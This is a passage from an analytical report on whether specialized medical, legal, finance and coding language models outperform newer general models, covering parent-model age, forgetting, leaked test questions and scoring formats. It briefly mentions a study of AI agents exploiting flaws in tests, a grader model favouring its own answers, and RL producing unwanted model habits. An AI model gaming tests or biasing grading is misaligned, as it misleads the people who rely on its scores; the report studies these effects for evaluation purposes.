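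Akhauri and colleagues suggest that catastrophic forgetting explains the losses. That is plausible, although the model got worse at the same task it was being trained on. The way the data were built may matter. The programs were answers to about 4,000 programming problems, and the model wasn't given the input each program received, so it had to rely on having seen other answers to the same problem. A set of 1,024 examples can cover only about a quarter of those problems, and the model may have forgotten what it had learned about the rest. The model is also tiny and outputs only numbers, so the exact losses probably don't carry over to a chatbot.

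Still, before this extra tuning, the study's small specialist model was clearly better than GPT-5, a frontier model of 2025, at predicting memory use and speed, even when GPT-5's prompt included around 50 solved examples.

### What makes training broad?

Training data in several programming languages isn't necessarily broad. Akhauri and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and varied whether most came from one, two, four or six languages. On eight languages the model had never trained on, the correlation averaged about 0.40 with one language, 0.39 with two, 0.30 with four and 0.37 with six. They suspect that a variety of problems helps more than repeating the same problems in several languages.

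Abed and colleagues tested the effect of problem variety more directly by tuning Phi-2 on either 5,000 very similar problems or 5,000 varied ones. The model scored 50.0% on HumanEval after tuning on the similar problems and 56.7% after tuning on the varied ones. Waheed and colleagues found that models tuned on a single language wrote worse code than models tuned on all ten. This is weaker evidence that variety helps, because the single-language models had only about a tenth as many examples.

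These experiments suggest that variety helps, but none shows that variety itself protects general ability. Abed and colleagues measured general ability only after varied training. The Tencent study differs from theirs in many other ways, including the parent models, the amount of data, and the use of raw files instead of problems with solutions. A better test would tune the same model on equal amounts of varied and repetitive code, then check how well it follows instructions, expresses confidence and answers questions outside programming.

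### What developers did in 2026

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, specialized Kimi K2.5, an open general model with about a trillion weights. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on mostly code. After a short round of SFT, the company used RL on programming tasks inside a copy of its own product, so that the model trained with the tools it would later use.

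The table compares Composer 2 with the model it was built from and two OpenAI models, all running in Cursor's software. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's engineers, while the other two tests are public. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Type | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | General parent | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | Code specialist | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
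| GPT-5.3 Codex | Code specialist | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Generalist | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 beat Kimi, the model it was built from, on every test, but its 25-point gain on CursorBench probably came from learning to use Cursor's tools as well as learning to program. Kimi's developer, using different software, reports that Kimi scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would leave Composer 2 less than a point ahead.

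During RL for coding, the model also developed some unwanted behaviours, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the command line when it had other tools. Cursor watched for these behaviours and sometimes added rewards to correct them. It also tests whether the model follows instructions and leaves code alone when a user only asks a question, but the published results cover coding accuracy and efficiency. RL may cause less forgetting than SFT, but without general test scores we can't tell how much general ability Composer 2 kept.

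The main argument for Composer 2 was price. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* lists it at $2.50 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for GPT-5.4 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. For a company that runs a coding assistant all day, a slightly less accurate specialist could be the better purchase.

OpenAI instead merged its coding model into its general one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the general model includes the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex and also improves on work with spreadsheets, presentations and documents. heise online's *GPT-5.4* describes this as combining separate lines of models for reasoning, coding and office work. In Cursor's tests, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all three benchmarks, though OpenAI's own figures for Terminal-Bench put the older coding model ahead, 77.3% to 75.1%. These results show that OpenAI could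 build a generalist about as good at coding as its specialist, but not that general training made it better at coding, because GPT-5.4 is also newer.

Cursor has since moved in the same direction. It built its next coding specialist, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5 again, according to Cursor. But in July 2026, after Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor, the two released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as a model for coding and other work done by agents. They trained it on trillions of tokens of Cursor data but kept the mixture "deliberately broader" than Composer's so that it could also handle finance and legal work, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* Cursor presents the later Grok 4.7 as a model for both coding and knowledge work. Cursor became Grok Build on November 30, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

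These decisions aren't evidence that specialization damaged the earlier models. A company may prefer a general model because it can sell it to more people, and SpaceXAI had far more computing power to train a new model from scratch than Cursor had needed to adapt an existing one. But both companies now train general models on large amounts of coding data, so a buyer who wants a strong coding model will often end up with a generalist.

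## How much of the gap comes from an older or smaller parent model?

An outdated parent model explains the whole gap for some specialized models and only part of it for others. A medical model can improve on its parent and still lose to a newer general model, in which case the gap comes from the parent's age rather than from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning made some specialized models worse than their parents, so they would have trailed even if general models had not improved.

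### Splitting the gap in two

If a specialist, its parent and a newer general model have all taken the same test, simple arithmetic separates the two causes:

$$\text{specialist} - \text{generalist} = (\text{specialist} - \text{parent}) + (\text{parent} - \text{generalist})$$

The first bracket is the matched comparison, which measures the effect of the extra training. The second measures how far the parent trails the newer model. The journal cases that Dorfner and colleagues used allow this calculation for Meditron-7B and Med42-70B, two medical models based on Llama 2. The newer general models are the Llama 3 models of about the same size. The first three columns of figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last three are differences in percentage points.

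| Specialist and test | Specialist | Llama 2 chat | Llama 3 Instruct | Whole gap | Due to adaptation | Due to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, JAMA | 12.9 | 44.3 | 57.1 | −44.2 | −31.4 | −12.8 |
| Med42-70B, JAMA | 52.9 | 45.7 | 65.0 | −12.1 | +7.2 | −19.3 |
| Meditron-7B, NEJM | 4.9 | 26.8 | 64.3 | −59.4 | −21.9 | −37.5 |
| Med42-70B, NEJM | 56.5 | 43.5 | 74.6 | −18.1 | +13.0 | −31.1 |

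Med42 improved with medical training but was still overtaken. It answered about ten more of the 140 JAMA questions correctly than Llama 2 did, which could be chance. Its NEJM lead is less likely to be chance because it is larger and based on 347 questions.

For Meditron, adaptation accounts for about 70% of the JAMA gap and 37% of the NEJM gap. The NEJM share is hard to interpret because Llama 2 scored only 26.8% there, so adaptation couldn't have lowered the score by more than that. Meditron probably had more trouble with giving usable answers than with medicine. Its 4.9% score is worse than random guessing on any test with fewer than 20 options per question, and Dorfner and colleagues had to move the case description to the end of the prompt before the model produced comprehensible output.

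The Llama 2 scores also come from the chat version, which Meta had instruction-tuned, whereas the parent of both specialists is the plain pretrained version. The plain version would probably have scored lower. If so, the table overstates the harm to Meditron and understates the benefit to Med42.

### Newer training or more weights?

Because the models in each row are about the same size, the last column mostly reflects newer training. Increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 70 billion weights raised its accuracy on the JAMA cases only from 44.3% to 45.7%, while Llama 3 reached 57.1% with 8 billion. Size mattered more on the NEJM cases, where the larger Llama 2 beat the smaller by almost 17 points. But the small Llama 3 beat the larger Llama 2 there by 21 points.

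Dorfner and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as Llama 2. They think this text probably included nearly all the biomedical writing freely available online. A developer who fine-tunes Llama 3 on public medical articles may therefore be using text that was already in its training data. Llama 2's training data would have included less of that text.

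In finance, the parent model can account for a large share of the gap. On the test of finding errors in Chinese financial documents, DianJin-R1-7B scored six points higher than its parent, but that parent scored 30 points lower than Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size.

### Medical models that improved and still lost

Ren and colleagues ran this comparison on a larger scale, testing 13 medical models with fewer than 10 billion weights, along with their parents, on eight existing sets of medical questions. Twelve of the 13 did better than their parents. The exception, ClinicalGPT-R1, seems to have been released with faulty weights. When asked how to stop a cough, it repeated its answer several times and then moved on to questions about cell biology and algebra.

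The largest relative gains over their parent models were 19% for BioMed-R1-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1, and 17% for MedGemma-4B. Yet Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average of all, 66.0% compared with 61.3% for BioMed-R1. Medical training raised BioMed-R1's average by 9.8 points, but Llama 3.1 had started 14.5 points behind Qwen3-8B, so BioMed-R1 still trailed by 4.7 points.

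Some of Qwen's lead comes from language. One of the eight sets is in Chinese, where Qwen3-8B scored 66.8% and BioMed-R1 scored 40.4%. Without that set, Qwen's lead shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.7. Medical models also scored highest on four of the eight sets, including rare diseases and the difficult MedXpertQA. A hospital that works in English and sees many rare diseases could reasonably have chosen a medical model over Qwen3-8B.

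Ren and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the existing tests. For example, some MedQA questions refer to an image the dataset doesn't include. So they built MR-Bench from the records of 1,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients, taking 250 from each of four periods. In one task, the model is given the patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and part of the prescription list, and must identify the missing drugs. In the other, it chooses the procedures the patient needed. Each question has eight options, several of which may be correct, and many of the wrong drugs interact dangerously with a correct one.

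The researchers used only the parts of the notes that describe the patient on arrival, so that the question would not reveal the outcome. An answer is marked correct only if it matches what the hospital did, so a model can lose marks for a reasonable alternative.

The next table splits the gap to Qwen3-8B for both kinds of test. Accuracy is in percent and the differences are in percentage points.

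| Specialist and test | Parent | Specialist | Qwen3-8B | Due to adaptation | Due to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-R1-8B, existing tests | 51.5 | 61.3 | 66.0 | +9.8 | −14.5 |
| BioMed-R1-8B, MR-Bench | 28.5 | 39.7 | 43.6 | +11.2 | −15.1 |
| MedGemma-4B, existing tests | 44.0 | 51.6 | 66.0 | +7.6 | −22.0 |
| MedGemma-4B, MR-Bench | 37.1 | 26.9 | 43.6 | −10.2 | −6.5 |

BioMed-R1 improved on a weak parent on both the existing tests and the hospital records. MedGemma's gap on the existing tests comes entirely from its parent, Gemma 3, but on hospital records it scored 27% below Gemma 3 in relative terms, and adaptation accounts for most of its deficit. Nearly all of that loss came from choosing procedures, where accuracy fell from 50.4% to 32.4%. MedGemma may have struggled with questions that have several right answers, which are rare in exam collections, or it may have become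 worse at reading records, but the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Size matters more on these records than on the journal cases. GPT-5 scored 64.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 61.3%, about 20 points above the best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. But even these 2025 frontier models got more than a third of the decisions wrong.

### The gain depends on the parent

Results on MR-Bench suggest that the gain from a medical dataset depends on the parent model, so adding the gain from an old model to a new model's score may be misleading. HuatuoGPT-o1 has versions built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with the same training. The Llama version improved by 31% over its parent and the Qwen version by 1.5%. The Qwen version still scored higher, at 41.0% to 37.3%, because Qwen2.5 was much better to begin with.

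The Chinese legal models followed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B gained more than twice as much from legal training as Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B still finished ahead. A better parent has fewer mistakes to correct and may already have learned some of the same material. So a large published gain over an old parent is weak evidence that the training would add much to a current one.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

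Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a finance model with 50 billion weights, on a mix of financial and general text. It had no parent model, so the gap can't be split in the same way, but older general models can serve as a rough baseline. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4 and three earlier general models, one of them more than three times BloombergGPT's size. The last row shows accuracy and the others show F1 scores, all out of 100.

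| Task | Best earlier generalist | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 50 | 51 | 86 |
| Sentiment towards a company or topic | 53.12 | 75.07 | 88.11 |
| Classifying headlines | 79.41 | 82.20 | 86.00 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.98 | 60.82 | 56.71 |
| Multi-step questions about financial tables | 36.31 | 43.41 | 76.48 |

BloombergGPT beat the earlier general models on four of the five tasks, so training on financial text probably helped. But GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five, and by 33 points on the questions that need the most calculation. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason. Age can explain little of the gap, because the two models came out in the same year.

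General progress in language models let GPT-4 outperform the broad finance model, but not two small models that were each trained for one task. A small BERT model trained only to classify headlines scored 95.36, and a much simpler statistical model trained on similar agreements scored 82.70 at finding names.

Better prompting can widen the gap further without a new model. Medprompt, which Ren and colleagues describe in their survey, searches a collection of solved questions for those most similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt as examples. It then runs the question several times with the answer options in a different order and takes the majority answer, which reduces any preference for a particular position, such as option A. Because Medprompt doesn't change the model's weights, a hospital could use it with a new general model the day it comes out. A fair test would use the same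 prompting method with the specialist model.

### Harvey's custom model

Harvey, the legal software company, went through a similar change. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the company first tried ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval for case law research and found both inadequate. It then worked with OpenAI to train a custom GPT-4 on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, starting with Delaware cases and expanding to all US case law. LawSites' *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024) shows that the US version existed by May 2024.

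Lawyers from ten large firms compared answers from Harvey's custom model with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. This is close to a matched comparison, and it strongly favours specialization, although Harvey and OpenAI both had an interest in the result. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg said the lawyers usually preferred the custom answer because it was longer and more complete, so the 97% doesn't measure accuracy alone. He also said the model didn't make up cases.

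A year later, in May 2025, Harvey reported that seven models, including three from outside OpenAI, outperformed the system it had first tested on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks. It cited better general reasoning about law as its reason for adding Anthropic's and Google's models. Harvey did not say that the original system was the custom case-law model, or that it had retired that model. The announcement therefore shows that general models outperformed an earlier Harvey product, but not necessarily the case-law model.

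General models kept improving after that. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that base models scored about 60% on that test in the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 90% with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. A specialist model that led by 20 points at the start of that period would have ended it 10 points behind unless someone retrained it.

### Why specialists keep falling behind

A developer has to pick a parent model before training starts, and the parent gets older from then on. Collecting data and training take months. A hospital then needs to check the model on its own patients, and some medical products also need a regulator's approval. Changing the weights may require repeating those checks. Meanwhile, companies keep releasing new general models, which any buyer can try immediately.

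A parent model that Harvey used recently had two successors within about four months. In June, Applied Compute and Harvey announced that they had specialized GLM-5.1, an open general model (*Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey*, 2026). By August Harvey was training GLM-5.2, and by the end of October GLM-5.3 was on a public leaderboard.

In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a speaker from Harvey says specialist training wasn't worthwhile in the past because it "quickly got absorbed by the next pre-trained model". The speaker thinks this has changed now that open models are competitive.

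### Repeating the training on a newer parent

If the parent model is the problem, a developer can repeat the training on a better one and reuse much of the expensive preparation, including the data, practice tasks and grading criteria. The MeditronFO team gave six parent models the same medical training, and Harvey has now specialized several open models for legal work.

Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes training GLM-5.1 on tasks that used files of client documents. A judge model checked its work against a long list of criteria written for each task. Training raised the share of criteria it met from 85.3% to 91.3%, above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the strongest general models at the time. The share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, still behind Opus. It also reported fewer findings that weren't in the documents, even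 though the training didn't specifically penalise them.

Harvey Tenet followed two months later, and Artificial Lawyer covered it in August in *Harvey Tenet, Nashville, Legal Innovators +* (2026). Harvey built it on Kimi K3, using about 1,750 practice tasks and roughly 150 of Nvidia's B300 processors over two months. Harvey used LoRA, but if the processors ran throughout, the work still took about 216,000 processor-hours. Human experts also had to write and correct some of the data. A law firm with one narrow use for a model could hardly justify repeating this every few months, but a company selling to many firms might.

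Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as Kimi K3 on Harvey's main legal test, a gain of nine percentage points. The gain on contracts was two points, or about one task in a set of 50. Harvey also reports that Tenet has a large lead over Kimi K3 on an outside test of corporate law, but part of that lead may come from how Harvey ran the test. Running Kimi K3 in Harvey's own software raised its score from 58.8% to 67.5%, and Harvey used the lower, published figure in its main comparison.

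It's unclear whether Tenet still leads newer general models. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tested 33 models on a revised version of Harvey's test at the end of October, but not Tenet. Gemini 4 Argon came first, completing 27.08% of tasks, while Kimi K3 completed 12.92%. A specialist that doubled Kimi's score would reach about 26%, just below Gemini, although this is only a rough estimate because the test was revised. Outside developers can't download Gemini's weights, so the strongest general model may not be available as a parent.

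A newer general model isn't always better at a particular job, either. On the same leaderboard, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below Kimi K3, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.17% and 7.08%. Developers therefore need to test each new parent model on the intended task before paying to specialize it.

### Losses that an old parent can't explain

When a specialist is compared with its own parent, the second bracket in the equation is zero, so any remaining loss must come from the adaptation or from how the researchers ran the test.

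Several of the losses described earlier are of this kind, including those of OpenBioLLM-70B in recognizing missing information, Fin-R1 in finding financial errors, and the Tencent code models in writing programs. Starting from a newer parent might raise the final scores of such models, but the same training could still make them worse than that parent.

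## How much of the evidence is distorted by leaked test questions and uneven tests?

Leaked test questions probably add only a few points to most medical exam scores, while practice with a test's format can change a score by 20 points or more. Either can inflate the scores of a specialist or a generalist. Some of the specialists' best results are due to exam practice, and some of their worst to trouble with answer formats. The specialists' losses that are hardest to dismiss come from tasks where neither leaked questions nor familiarity with the format matters much, such as noticing that a patient's record doesn't contain the answer.

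### What a leaked question does to a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or near copies, in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share $m$ of the questions and has an accuracy of $a$ on the rest. Its score will be

$$s = m + (1-m)\,a$$

If a model has memorized 20% of a test's questions and its true accuracy is 60%, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. The gain is eight points rather than 20 because the model would have answered most of the memorized questions correctly anyway.

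Which model benefits depends on where the questions leaked. If they were in the specialist's medical training data, the specialist gains eight points on its parent without knowing any more medicine. If they were on the public web, a frontier model trained on much of the web may gain the same eight points on an older specialist.

As with the journal cases, a leak of test questions into the parent's training data mostly cancels out in a matched comparison unless fine-tuning makes the specialist forget the answers. The specialist's score would then fall from 68% to 60%, which would look like a loss of skill even though its true accuracy hadn't changed.

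### Practising for a test without seeing it

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on the type of question used in the test. Jeong and colleagues left Med42 out of their comparisons on medical knowledge because its developers had trained it on all the question sets involved. These sets have separate training and test portions, so Med42 may never have been trained on the test questions themselves. But it had still been trained on similar questions, and the general model it was built from might not have been. Clinical-Camel's training data also included 4,000 MedQA questions.

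Med42 still had an advantage on less familiar material, beating the chat version of Llama 2 by 13 points on the NEJM cases. OpenBioLLM-70B is a better example of a lead that disappeared. Dorfner and colleagues describe the OpenBioLLM models as the state of the art on licensing-exam questions at the time, but the 70-billion-parameter version only matched Llama 3 on the journal cases. Its developers haven't disclosed its training data, so outsiders can't check why.

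*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much this kind of practice matters for general models. The researchers compared 56 pretrained models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 on a test of grade-school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, and the gap shrank to about half a point on both tests.

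Memorized questions are an unlikely explanation for the original gap, because a leak should have helped the newer models whatever the question format. On two other tests, the newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each model by which answer it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They did have an advantage when the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice.

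In the earlier comparison of old and new parent models, some of Llama 3's large lead over Llama 2 on multiple-choice journal cases may come from training on exam-style questions. The share of the gap attributed to the parent's age therefore isn't purely a difference in medical ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

Developers can give a model practice on benchmark-like text during pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and training on the top 10%. A model trained this way may get better at the task, but it will also look better than a rival whose developer chose data for other purposes.

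Most of a fine-tuned model's apparent gains can come from familiarity with the task. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning and that beat the original model by 27 points on average in published results. Wang and Heckel gave all the models a short round of RL on one solved problem. They then trained each model on the test's own questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. After this training, the fine-tuned versions' average lead over the original model almost disappeared.

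Models trained on half of the test questions did almost as well on the half that the researchers had kept back, which suggests that they hadn't just memorized answers. One exception was a version trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which kept its lead. Some specialized medical models, including MedGemma, also learned from a stronger model's answers, so their gains may be more durable than the average result suggests.

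Wang and Heckel then applied the method to hospital cases in which the model must diagnose a patient from the history, examination, laboratory results and scans. The score of the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma-4B's rose from 69.4% to 86%. Even a model specialized for medicine can therefore score well below its ability on an unfamiliar medical task.

### Choosing the version that scores best

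Repeated testing can inflate a score even if the training data contain no similar questions. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests them all on the same 500 questions. If their chance errors are independent, the best version will score about 64% on average. If the developer publishes that score, about four points of it come from luck and will disappear on new questions.

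*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit flaws in tests, lists repeated use of the same held-out questions as one way a test leaks into a model. Dorfner and colleagues raise the same concern about medical models, whose developers repeatedly use the same few exams. The concern also applies to general models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining mixtures by testing candidates on benchmarks.

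### Looking for leaks

The most direct way to check for leaked questions is to compare the training data with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 tasks used to train coding agents with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near duplicates and tasks with a similar meaning. The last two checks can catch paraphrased questions, which a search for identical text misses. But most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has memorised test questions.

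Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The best models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions. The two MedGemma models succeeded on 15.5% and 17.9%, so they showed less sign of having memorized the exams than the leading general models.

Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct than on those it couldn't. If a model can reconstruct a quarter of the questions, that difference adds only about 1.9 points (0.25 × 7.4) to its overall score. When the researchers withheld the answer options, the difference was 14.5 points, which would add about 3.6 points to the overall score.

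These estimates are rough. A model may have seen a question without being able to reconstruct it, which would make the true effect larger. On the other hand, a model can sometimes infer the question from distinctive options, and easy questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer. The study also compared the larger and smaller models from each of six providers. On questions that only the larger model answered correctly, its reconstruction rate was 6.5 points below usual. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain why the larger models did better.

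Another method is to quiz a model by having it pick the original wording of a test question from slightly altered copies. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) used this quiz on exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. For MedGemma-27B, estimated contamination was 7% to 16% for the 2015 exams and 5% to 10% for the 2026 exams. But the estimates for other models did not consistently fall for newer exams, even though the 2026 exams had had far less time to spread online. The quiz may therefore partly measure something other than leaks, such as a preference for natural wording.

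### What happens when the questions change

Changing a question tests whether a model can still answer when a memorized option or a familiar format no longer helps. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the researchers removed the answer options. MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points, while the general models fell by about 24 to 37 points.

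Removing the options also changed the ranking. With them, MedGemma-27B narrowly beat two much larger general models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Based on the study's figures for cost per correct answer, it scored about 49% without them, compared with about 54% for Llama 4 Maverick and 57% for Mistral Large 3.

These results don't establish that medical training makes models depend on the answer options. On MedBullets, a newer set of 303 questions, MedGemma-4B's drop was close to average, and two general models had the largest drops. The study also didn't test Gemma 3, the model MedGemma is built on, so it can't show whether MedGemma inherited this weakness.

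Lasik and colleagues did test a specialist alongside a model nearly the same as the one it was fine-tuned from. They took Polish medical exam questions, some with official English versions, and changed them in three ways. When the options were combinations of numbered statements, such as "1 and 3", the models had to list every true statement. When an option said that two other answers were both correct, the researchers deleted it and asked for all the correct answers. In other questions, they replaced the correct answer with "none of the answers is correct". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

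| Model | Type | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Generalist | 60.0 | 19.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical specialist | 60.8 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Generalist | 67.1 | 22.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Medical specialist | 57.4 | 26.7 |
| Meditron3-70B | Medical specialist | 56.4 | 25.9 |
| Average of seven generalists | | 62.6 | 25.7 |
| Average of seven medical specialists | | 44.9 | 17.3 |

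MedGemma went from leading Gemma by less than a point to trailing it by almost six. The Polish language doesn't explain this, because MedGemma fell even further on the English versions, by 52.0 points compared with Gemma's 41.6. But OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 overtook Llama 3.3, which had beaten them by about ten points on the original questions. Overall, generalists kept about 41% of their original score and specialists about 38%, so neither group clearly depended more on the original format.

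Much of the fall comes from harsher scoring rather than from models losing shortcuts. A model that identified four out of five true statements got no credit, and random guessing would rarely produce an exact match. Altered tests can also raise a model's score for the wrong reason. MediPhi, a small medical model, improved by 3.8 points on the altered Polish exams because it chose "none of the answers is correct" too often.

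Testing models on cases written after their training is a cleaner way to avoid leaks. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drew 6,605 questions from 1,407 recent case reports, and the best of 26 models got only 35.7% of the cases right. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities where verified physicians had given advice. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases that appeared after their training cutoff than on the full set.

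Yan and colleagues also tested six models on cases from January 2026, first without help and then with retrieved medical documents. Scores are percentages of the available points.

| Model | Type | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan M3 | Medical specialist | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | Generalist | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
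| GPT-OSS 120B | Generalist | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Generalist | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Generalist | 15.4 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

The only specialist model in the table had the smallest drop in score, but it was also the newest, released in the same month as the cases. Yan and colleagues attribute the drops partly to contamination, but scores may also have dropped because medical guidance had changed or the new cases were harder. Retrieval recovered some of the loss for every model, as we would expect if their knowledge was outdated. This recovery doesn't rule out contamination, because retrieved documents could also help a model that had relied on memorized cases.

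### Knowing the answer but failing the format

A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong if the model doesn't give it in the expected format. The prompt can also distort scores. Lasik and colleagues found that an earlier prompt for the Polish exams included a sample answer, which pushed models towards that answer. The old test seriously underestimated both Meditron3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B, a general model. After the researchers removed the sample and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers, Meditron3-70B's average rose from 16.8% to 55.8% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 42.9% to 63.1%.

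The scoring program can also overstate accuracy. Because some models mention several options while reasoning, Ren and colleagues scored both the first and the last option in each response and reported whichever method gave the higher accuracy on each dataset. This avoids penalizing a model for its style, but slightly favors models whose first and last options often differ.

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) tested medical models on the same kinds of questions in different formats. The table gives average accuracy in percent. A language model graded the open answers.

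| Model | How it relates to the others | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Parent of the next three models | 13.4 | 43.2 |
| AlphaMed | Medical RL on multiple-choice questions | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Medical SFT on synthetic reasoning | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| m1 | Medical SFT on a stronger model's answers | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Parent of MedGemma | 30.4 | 36.6 |
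| MedGemma 4B | Medical specialist | 37.1 | 43.2 |

Neither AlphaMed's multiple-choice score nor its open-answer score is a good measure of how its medical ability compares with its parent's. AlphaMed scored about triple its parent's result on multiple choice but less than half of it on open answers. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the parent's multiple-choice score rose to 31.2%, which cut AlphaMed's lead from 27 points to six. AlphaMed's open-answer score rose to 24.5%, still far below its parent's.

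RL on multiple-choice questions doesn't have to cause this problem. The researchers' own version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained that way, scored 39.3% on multiple choice and 46.3% on open answers. When they used SFT to teach the model to give ranked lists, it kept writing lists whatever the question asked for, and scored 1.2% on open answers. MedGemma did better than its parent model in both formats, which makes its gain more convincing than AlphaMed's.

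General models also have format problems. *MediQAl* (2025) reports that some general reasoning models, when answering a set of French medical questions, invented answer options while thinking and then replied with only the letter of one of them.

### Graders and benchmark authors

Open-ended answers avoid some of these problems but need a grader. In a study by Lasik and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270 of 743 answers, while medical experts accepted 220. The model tended to reward overlap with the reference answer and missed errors elsewhere in the response, so it would favour a specialist model that had learned the wording of exam answers.

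Detailed criteria help AI judges agree with physicians. In a check by Yan and colleagues on 50 cases, an AI judge's overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with physicians' scores, and the judge tended to favour longer answers. When the same model graded against criteria written for each case, the correlation rose to 0.54. But the grader was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first in the full test. The earlier finding that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers suggests that a shared style may have contributed to that result.

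Companies have an interest in which benchmarks people use. OpenEvidence's complaint about HealthBench was reasonable partly because a competitor had written the benchmark. Specialist developers have the same conflict of interest when they report gains on their own tests, as Cursor and Harvey do.

A company's objection to a study of its own product can still be correct. Kucharski describes a study in which ChatGPT Health appeared to underestimate 52% of emergencies. The researchers had required a multiple-choice answer after one message, so the model couldn't ask questions. When OpenAI reran the test without that restriction, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the cases that had looked dangerous. A group at Macquarie University also concluded that the 52% figure depended heavily on the test format.

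### Which findings against specialists hold up

The finding that most medical models from 2023 and 2024 improved little on the general models they were built from holds up well, because Jeong and colleagues accounted for uneven prompts, chance differences and Med42's training on exam questions. The claim that medical training caused these models to lose medical knowledge is weaker, because many of their score losses disappeared when they could output only an answer letter.

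OpenBioLLM-70B's trouble with missing information is much harder to attribute to the test. The patient records were fictional and came with the questions, so memorized exam answers would have been little help. The model also nearly matched its base model, Llama 3, when the answer was in the record, so it could handle the format. A better prompt might have reduced the 29-point gap on missing information, but to close it, the prompt would have had to help OpenBioLLM far more than Llama 3.

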